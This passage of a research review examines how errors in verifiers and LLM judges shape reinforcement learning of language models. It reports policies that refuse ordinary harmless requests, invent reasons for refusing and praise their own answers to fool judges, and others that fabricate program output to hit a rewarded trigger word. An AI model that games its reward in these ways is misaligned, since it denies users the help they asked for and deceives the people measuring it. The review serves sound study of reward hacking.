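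Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are good.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that the average advantage of good answers then exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$. If a quarter of the policy's answers are good, the difference is 2.31 with a perfect judge and 1.21 with the judge in the example.

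### Slower learning or a worse policy

Rad and colleagues use this result to predict how the share of bad answers to a prompt, $p$, changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy writes some good and some bad answers, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, the bad answers eventually disappear. Errors then change the rate of learning but not the policy's fate, which is the claim the title refers to. If $J$ is zero, the policy stays where it is on average, and if $J$ is negative, bad answers take over.

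The prediction assumes that errors are random, that the policy already writes a correct answer sometimes, and that training takes very small steps and continues indefinitely. The basic equation also leaves out the KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding that penalty makes the policy settle at a mixture of good and bad answers whose proportions depend on $J$, so a less reliable judge gives a worse policy even after unlimited training.

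Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and planting errors in the checker. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and in that time the policies trained with errors didn't catch up with the one trained without them. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy scored 20.8 with a perfect checker and, with $J$ at 0.3, 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

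The formula may explain why false positives do more harm here. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, a judge with a $J$ of 0.3 gives good answers an average lead of 1.26 if all its errors are false negatives, but only 0.70 if they are all false positives. The lead is smaller with false positives because they make the rewards more variable, and GRPO divides by that variation. For a policy that is right 80% of the time, the two figures are reversed. False positives may therefore be the more harmful random error only while the policy gets most answers wrong.

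### Errors in whole groups and in single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the way errors are grouped affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small Python problems, rewarding each program by the share of three unit tests it passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for every answer in a response group, choosing at random again each time a problem came up. They then measured the policy with the correct tests on 90 other problems, where it scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training without errors.

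At every tested error rate up to 20%, the trained policy scored within one point of that baseline. The loss was 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much larger at 40%. Each average comes from three to six runs and is imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points below the baseline to 1.8 points above it.

The policy can tolerate so many reversed groups because a reversal changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If 30% of the groups push the policy the wrong way and 70% the right way, 40% of the correct push remains on average, which is also the value of $J$ in this case.

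Errors in single answers did more damage. The table shows the final scores at an error rate of 10% for two policies.

| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

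All four kinds of error reduce the average reward signal equally until GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes their effects differ. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Reversing all eight verdicts ties the answers at zero, so the policy doesn't change. Reversing one verdict gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38, so the policy learns to avoid a correct answer. At an error rate of 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one reversed verdict. As the policy improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so this problem becomes more common. Still, most of the figures for errors below the group level come from one or two runs.

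Real checkers often make the same mistake on several answers in a group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within a group. Answers to one question tend to share a form, such as a fraction, that the checker may misread. Some questions are also harder to check, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes. These shared errors differ from Plesner and colleagues' reversals because they don't push the policy in the wrong direction. If all eight answers are fractions and the checker rejects every fraction, they all get a zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

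### Tolerance depends on the policy

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that a policy tolerated even more errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for all answers to randomly chosen questions. When they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, the policy's accuracy on the test set MATH-500 peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. They didn't reverse the rewards for single answers because they expected this only to slow learning. That expectation conflicts with Plesner and colleagues' results. The difference in algorithm may explain the conflict, since PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation.

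Lv and colleagues' policy rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500 with a very unreliable reward, but the correctness of the reward may have contributed little to that gain. The researchers also trained a policy with a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "First I need to". That policy peaked at 70.21%, before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer. The model could apparently solve many of the problems already and needed training mainly to start reasoning at length. With different instructions, the same model scored 40.8% before training (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Mirage or Method?*).

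A less capable policy was much more fragile. When Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell to zero when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions. $J$ is 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

Wu and colleagues tested this dependence by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics or logic puzzles with correct, random or incorrect rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent on three of their eleven tests.

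| Test | Policy | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| | Llama | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| SynLogic puzzles | Qwen | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| | Llama | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| KOR-Bench operations | Qwen | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| | Llama | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Correct rewards always gave the best policy. Bad rewards helped mostly on tasks the model could already solve, as measured by the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is right. Memorized test questions can't fully explain the gains from bad rewards. Qwen may have seen the mathematics test before, since given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But bad rewards also improved both models on the KOR-Bench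 operation questions, none of which either model could complete this way.

Given these results, a policy's improvement is weak evidence that the judge was reliable enough. A fair test needs a task the policy can't yet do well, or at least a comparison with a policy trained on random rewards. The literature is weak on this point because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy use a Qwen model.

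### When the policy learns to trigger an error

Egashira and colleagues put systematic errors into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose problems that their two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, got right about 20% of the time before training and about 90% after training with a perfect checker. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems, with four answers to each. As in the earlier experiments, random errors generally slowed learning but didn't change the final accuracy much.

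Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting marker, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic. Another checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both policies learned late but still improved, so an initial false-negative rate close to 100% did less harm than many lower false-positive rates.

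Systematic false positives were far more damaging. In one experiment, the checker accepted every correct answer and also any wrong answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stopped rising at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

The choice of word mattered because the policy also learned the behavior that usually came with it. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly. To include "python", the policy wrote a short program and then made up its output. In both cases, the policy was right 20% of the time early in training, so an answer without the rewarded word earned about 0.2 on average, while an answer with it always earned 1.

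$J$ does not predict this collapse. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 1 and $J$ could not fall below zero. If few wrong answers contained the word at first, $J$ was close to 1 when training began. The theory fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, but the policy can shift toward wrong answers that the checker always accepts.

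Egashira and colleagues propose a better predictor, which they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is the average of the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect checker would give to those of the policy's answers $y$ that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \mid t \text{ occurs in } y\big]$$

A positive conditional advantage means that answers with the trigger are better than average. The researchers trained one policy for each of many three-token triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative one tended to disappear before they did harm. This measure helps explain an error, but it requires a perfect checker and a list of suspected triggers, and developers who use LLM judges usually have neither.

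In another of their experiments, the more reliable of two checkers trained a worse policy, especially with OLMo. The less reliable checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number on either side. The policy soon gave near misses almost every time, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. The more reliable one accepted near misses only above the correct number, or only below it, so it made strictly fewer mistakes on any fixed set of answers. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided error pushes the policy to keep overestimating or underestimating.

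Using a perfect checker for one step in every ten mostly fixed the plateaus. The collapsing runs needed it every second step, and even then the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Some systematic errors are tied to the question, so the policy can't learn to exploit them, but they still do more harm as they become more common. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

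### Training with real judges

A real LLM judge makes both random and systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while LLM judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones ($J$ = 0.90). An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones ($J$ = 0.50). Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The reviewed studies also show that attackers can get LLM judges to accept bad answers, and a policy can come across the same weaknesses during training.

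In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared judges of different accuracy as rewards. They first tested the judges on 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one incorrect response. They then used four of the LLM judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO.

| Judge | Accuracy | $J$ implied by the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 0.22 |
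| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.80% | 0.90 |

The two most accurate judges improved the policy substantially. Gupta and Joshi state that judges at or below 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training, while those at or above 92% improved it. Yan and colleagues write more cautiously that weaker judges "may even degrade the model's capability". The result supports the idea that a more reliable judge trains a better policy, but the experiment doesn't locate a threshold because it included only one policy and no judge between 81% and 92% accuracy.

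The weaker judges' errors were probably systematic, or more frequent on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's. If the errors had been random, both judges should have improved the policy slowly, since $J$ is above zero for both, and Lv and colleagues' policy learned with a $J$ of only 0.2. A judge's accuracy can depend a lot on which answers it judges. On Yan and colleagues' harder test, made of answers on which five strong models disagreed, Qwen3-1.7B was right only 51.5% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B and 84.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

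Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with an LLM that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and 0.900 with the real tests. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of their errors, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

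A more accurate judge can also make errors that are easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al., 2025) compared rule-based checkers with LLM judges on mathematics. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary, the LLM judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but more vulnerable to reward hacking, so they could train worse policies.

### Why averaging several judges helps little

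If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average several. Averaging works well when judges make different mistakes. The random variation in the average of nine independent judges is a third of that of one judge. But if the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries only as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

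Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation ($\rho$) of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On about half of those 51 items, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction".

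Shared errors are especially harmful in training. If every judge on a panel overrates the same kind of answer, averaging their verdicts doesn't reduce that error, and training rewards the policy for producing more of those answers. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges, but these are closer to the random errors that training tolerates fairly well. Gupta and Joshi report that more elaborate ways of combining verdicts recovered at most 11% of what Kohli's panel lost through correlation. In the work they reviewed, nobody had tested these methods in reinforcement learning.

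### Tasks judged by preference

When the goal is to satisfy people's preferences, developers have no answer key from which to calculate $J$. They can estimate it by asking people to label a sample of the policy's answers as acceptable or not, but raters disagree, and a yes/no label doesn't record how much better one answer is than another. Training failures are also harder to notice without an answer key. The "python" run would have looked like a success from the checker's reward alone, because only the answer key showed that the policy had stopped doing arithmetic.

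Length, confidence and a friendly tone could have the same effect as a keyword, because they are common from the start and a policy can easily produce more of them. If they accompany answers people like, Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the policy would plateau. The policy could get worse if they replace useful content. This is an analogy from arithmetic, but policies do exploit judges on tasks without an answer key. In one rubric-graded experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, policies learned to use six of the eight biases that researchers had planted.

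Lv and colleagues provide some direct evidence about preferences. They trained reward models on people's choices between answers to open-ended questions, and kept three that were 65%, 75% and 85% accurate. They used each to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, then compared the policies on 200 held-out questions. GPT-4o judged every pair of answers in both orders, and three graduate students also judged the pairs.

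GPT-4o judged the policies' answers to 200 questions. Against the policy trained with the 75% reward model, the policy trained with the 85% model had a win rate only 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against the policy trained with the 65% model, the gap was 25 points. With 200 questions, a 4-point gap could easily be chance, but a 25-point gap is hard to explain that way. The students called fewer ties but reached similar overall results, with moderate to substantial agreement among themselves.

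People therefore preferred the policy trained with the much more accurate reward model, a result few experiments have shown directly. Accuracy may not be the only reason, because the 65% model's scores also had about a third of the variance of the 85% model's, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding a small bonus for reasoning phrases to the scores of low-scoring answers cut the 25-point lead to 8 points. As in mathematics, part of what the model failed to learn from the weaker reward was apparently a way of working it already knew.

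## Judges that reason before they score

Many recent LLM judges are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before giving a verdict. This usually makes them more accurate on fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tests whether it also makes them better rewards. The experiment is probably the most direct test of whether a more reliable judge trains a better policy. One model supplied the labels for every judge and graded every policy. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with that model before using the judge as a reward.

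### The design

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model stands in for people. This gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with downloadable weights. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read its reasoning. They avoided Qwen models because the smaller judges were all Qwen3, and models from the same family might have favored one another.

The gold judge gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Its instructions gave top priority to doing exactly what the user asked, followed by qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. In a preliminary experiment, policies had learned to write answers designed to trick the judge, so the researchers added a rule that any such answer counts as very poor.

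About 164,000 scored answers served as training data for judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for getting close to the gold score $s$ with their own score $\hat{s}$:

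$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

If the gold score is 7, a judge receives a reward of 0.95 for answering 5 and 0.40 for answering 0. An invalid score receives −1. This second stage, reinforcement learning, mainly reduced malformed outputs, such as those that repeated endlessly, from 5–10% after distillation alone to under 1%.

The researchers then used the judges to train three policies that could already follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They used GRPO with groups of eight answers to each prompt and, by default, no KL penalty. The reward was the judge's expected score, the same probability-weighted average that Google's researchers used when they had an LLM score answers directly. A run of 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran only the judge. At many points during training, the gold judge scored each policy's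 answers to 1,000 new prompts, but no people rated them.

### Agreement before training and scores afterwards

Liu and colleagues measured each judge's static agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, using Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied by 100 here). Training on the gold judge's labels greatly increased agreement, from 41.7 to 87.8 for Qwen3-14B without reasoning. Before training, reasoning gave most judges a clear advantage, but after training the gap was small.

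The table ranks six of the trained judges by agreement. "Reward hacking" means the policy's score from its own judge kept rising while its score from the gold judge did not.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Policy according to gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning distilled from gold judge | 89.3 | High score |
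| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning distilled from gold judge | 85.9 | High score |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |

Agreement with the gold judge does not predict the outcome here. The 4B judge with distilled reasoning had slightly lower agreement than the 14B judge without reasoning, yet its policies ended with far higher gold scores. The two judges with agreement of about 86 were even closer to each other, and they also led to opposite results. Differences of a point or two on 738 answers may be chance, but in that case agreement still can't help someone choose among these judges.

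One reason may be that sizeable errors can remain even when agreement is high. For scores like these, alpha measures disagreement as the average squared gap between the two judges. If the test-set scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, an alpha of 87.8 corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.5 points, and an alpha of 85.9 to about 1.6. The eight answers in a response group may differ by less than that.

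Only the reasoning judges trained by distillation on the gold judge's reasoning succeeded. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone also reasoned before scoring, but their policies failed in much the same way as those trained with judges that didn't reason. When the original Qwen3-4B was the reasoning judge, with no training on the gold judge's labels, its scores for the policies soon rose, but the gold judge's scores rose only slightly.

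The researchers also tried passing on the gold judge's thinking through rubrics. The gold judge wrote one for each prompt, and the 14B non-reasoning judge used them both in its own training and when scoring the policies. The rubrics raised the untrained model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and the trained one's from 87.8 to 89.7, the highest figure in the table, but they did not prevent reward hacking.

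These results pose a problem for replacing the gold judge with people. Preference data normally records which answer a person chose but not why. A reasoning judge trained on such data would learn from labels alone, as the judges that failed did.

### The effects of size, a KL penalty, reasoning effort and pairwise judging

With non-reasoning judges of every size, all policies showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most reached their own judge's maximum score of 9. A larger judge delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak, much as larger proxy reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A developer who could check the gold score regularly would therefore get some benefit from a larger judge by stopping training at the peak.

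A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues trained Llama with the 14B non-reasoning judge at four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold score showed similar hacking each time.

Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) still declined, though they reached a higher peak and declined less than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

To vary the amount of reasoning, the researchers ran the gold judge at three effort settings and distilled each into an 8B judge:

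| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores from that judge sooner and hacked it more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the high-effort judge. In this comparison, agreement and the policy's gold score do rise together.

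The low-effort judge was also trained on fewer examples, though, about 125,000 compared with about 165,000 for each of the others. The researchers kept only the examples on which the gold judge gave the same score as it did at high effort. This removed the examples where longer reasoning changed the score, which were probably the most instructive. Some of the effect credited to longer reasoning may therefore come from the training data.

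The pattern was the same when judges compared answers instead of scoring them, and each answer's reward was its win rate within its group. On fixed pairs, the trained 8B judge chose the same answer as the gold judge 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge had a high win rate against GPT-4o according to the gold judge, while the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. Training took about six times as long as with single scores, so the researchers tried only one judge size and one starting policy.

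### What the high-scoring policies had learned

So far, the experiment seems to show that a judge that reasons like the gold standard trains a policy that the gold standard scores highly. But with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which suggested to Liu and colleagues that the policies had discovered some effective strategy.

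When the researchers read the answers, they found that the strategy was to mislead the judge. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused ordinary, harmless requests, made up reasons for refusing, and praised its own answer. It did so consistently in the 100 examples they checked. The gold judge treated these reasons as valid and gave the answers high scores. Those scores are clearly wrong even without human ratings, because an unjustified refusal doesn't help a user who asked for an essay.

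The gold judge had a rule against this sort of answer from the beginning. The researchers changed the format, content and structure of its instructions, wrote rules aimed at this particular pattern, and put some of those rules in the system prompt, which a model is supposed to prioritize. None of this got the judge to detect the trick.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues used to study style, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini for the 500 harder prompts on subjects such as software and mathematics. The table gives scores after the benchmark's correction for style, and a score of 50% means the model is level with the baseline.

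| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with scores from 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

By these figures, a small policy that refuses to write ranks among the best models for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and nearly level with o3, both leading models of 2025. The policy trained by pairwise comparison scored higher still. It used related tactics, again including praise of its own answers, and matched o3 on the hard prompts as well. Without the style correction, it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, higher than any other model listed.

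Arena-Hard differs from the training setup in its judge, its prompts and its use of comparisons with a fixed baseline, so the weakness is not limited to gpt-oss-120b. But the result may not hold for every such policy or every judge. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did much worse on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models. The policy trained on single scores also did much worse on the hard prompts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may not reward these particular answers.

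### When the gold standard is another judge

A gold judge can expose only the errors it doesn't share. To make this precise, suppose that a small judge trained to imitate the gold judge gives an answer the score

$$r = q + e_{\text{gold}} + e_{\text{own}}$$

where $q$ is the quality a careful person would see, $e_{\text{gold}}$ is an error the small judge has taken over from the gold judge, and $e_{\text{own}}$ is the small judge's own error. The gold judge's score is $q + e_{\text{gold}}$. Training can raise $r$ through any of the three terms. If the policy exploits $e_{\text{own}}$, the two scores move apart, and the researchers see reward hacking. If it exploits $e_{\text{gold}}$, both scores rise and the policy appears to have improved.

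Static agreement measures only how small $e_{\text{own}}$ is on the test answers. A judge that copied the gold judge perfectly would have an agreement of 100 and would still overrate every answer that the gold judge overrates. Making the copy more faithful removes the easier errors, so the policy can score higher only by writing better answers or exploiting the gold judge's own weaknesses.

This offers a less flattering explanation of why distillation mattered so much. A judge that learns the gold judge's reasoning may also learn to be misled in the same way. Judges trained on labels alone would have developed different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect the policies' attempts to exploit those. Liu and colleagues conclude instead that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not just its verdicts, can be critical. Both explanations fit the results, and both may be true. The distilled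 judges may have given better guidance for the first several hundred steps and then passed on the gold judge's weakness.

A human comparison of saved versions of the policies would help decide between them. If people preferred a policy trained with a reasoning judge and saved at step 600 to the best version from a non-reasoning run, then training with the reasoning judge would have helped before the trick appeared. The experiment includes no such comparison, so it doesn't show that any of these judges trained a policy people like better.

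The failure of the reasoning judges is harder to notice. With a non-reasoning judge, the gold score fell, so anyone who checked it could stop training. But with a distilled reasoning judge, the gold score was highest when the answers were worst, and checking them with GPT-4.1 would have supported that high score. Researchers found the problem only by reading the answers.

The behavior changed late in training, so shorter experiments may have ended too early to show a similar change. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 100 steps, and Lv and colleagues trained each of their preference policies for 200. Steps differ in size between experiments, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a policy has much less opportunity to find a strategy like this one in a few hundred steps.

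### An experiment in which reasoning judges did worse

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), found the opposite ranking when it compared judges with and without reasoning on creative writing. Its gold judge was Qwen3-32B, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes, without reasoning first. On held-out pairs, it picked the more popular story 79% of the time. The gold judge then labeled other pairs of human-written stories to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to copy its verdicts directly, while reasoning judges learned by GRPO, with a reward for reaching the same verdict.

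The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO, in which the judge compares new stories that the policy writes during training. The policy can therefore learn to exploit the judge's errors, much as in GRPO.

According to the gold judge, the less accurate answer-only judges usually trained the better policy. The table gives the difference in Elo rating between the best versions of the two policies. A positive number means the policy trained with the answer-only judge was rated higher.

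| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average difference is 126 points, or about two wins in every three comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The intervals account for the limited number of comparisons but not for variation between training runs. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

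Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version as the reward to train a policy. The version from step 250 was a better reward than the one from step 300, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

Holding the policy closer to its starting point did not improve its gold rating in this experiment either. With an answer-only judge, the researchers varied the DPO setting that acts as the KL penalty weight. The peak rating was about 380 at the strongest setting, 0.1, and 1,122 at the weakest, 0.002.

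These findings conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they first appear to. The gold judge in the creative-writing experiment didn't reason, so the smaller judges had no gold reasoning to learn from. They learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, as did the reasoning judges that failed at Meta. In both experiments, the judges that did best worked like the gold judge. They had learned its reasoning if it reasoned, and answered immediately if it did. We would expect this if a policy's gold score depended partly on how many weaknesses its judge shares with the gold judge.

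Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility. On unfamiliar stories, trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models, and the answer-only judges may share more of those preferences with the answer-only gold judge. The researchers suggest a test of this but haven't run it.

They did have a different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, compare stories from the best policies in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. The gold judge's ratings for those settings imply about 60 wins on the usual Elo scale. The sample is small and the second judge used different criteria, but the shortfall suggests a good part of the advantage was specific to the gold judge.

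Another reason for caution is that, in the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A judge that compares one pair at a time can't detect this repetition, which would be obvious to someone who used the model for a week.

### A short run in which reasoning helped

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, found an advantage to reasoning before scoring. They trained several reward models from Qwen3-4B on the same preference data, including a conventional reward model and a generative one that wrote an assessment and then stated its scores. Their own method, LatentRM, also writes an assessment, but a separate scoring layer computes the score from it. Training favors assessments that help this layer rank answers correctly.

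They used each reward model to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 100 steps, then had Qwen3.7-Plus compare the policies, with a correction for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 56.9% of comparisons against the untrained policy and 58.5% against the policy trained with the conventional reward model, so training with the conventional model probably made the policy slightly worse. LatentRM's policy won only 51.5% against the policy trained with the generative reward model, a margin too small to show which is better.

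The choice of fixed test mattered again. On new examples from the same sources as its training data, the conventional reward model ranked answers better than the generative one, with an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.67 against 0.59. But it scored lower on RM-Bench, at 75.7% against 81.3%. The RM-Bench order matches the one that the policies' results suggest, as it nearly did for the four judges in the *RIGHTDIFF* comparison.

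The experiment provides little evidence about the kind of failure that Liu and colleagues found. Each method had only one run, which ended after 100 steps, long before Liu and colleagues' gold scores rose sharply. Here too, an LLM gave the final verdicts.

### Errors that several judges accept

Liu and colleagues suggest making judges more robust by training them on misleading answers, updating their instructions or rubrics as the policy changes, and combining several judges or prompts. There is some evidence on the last suggestion. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on school mathematics problems with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The reward was the verdict of an LLM judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

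Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers from the policies. Zhou combined Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges into a panel with a strict acceptance rule, and the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Telling judges to recompute the result, using stronger judges and training directly against the panel all failed to solve the problem. This is probably because a judge shown an answer tends to assess how plausible it looks, and different models find many of the same wrong answers plausible.

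Zhou found a "de-anchored" reward that kept the false-positive rate at zero throughout training. With this reward, the judge avoids anchoring its verdict on the policy's answer. That is feasible for a mathematics problem, which has one correct result that the judge can look for independently. An essay or a piece of advice has no such result, so it is hard to see how a judge could assess one without relying on what the policy wrote.

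## Rubric rewards graded by weaker and stronger judges

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics to split each broad judgment into many narrow ones. For a prompt $x$ with $k$ criteria, let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

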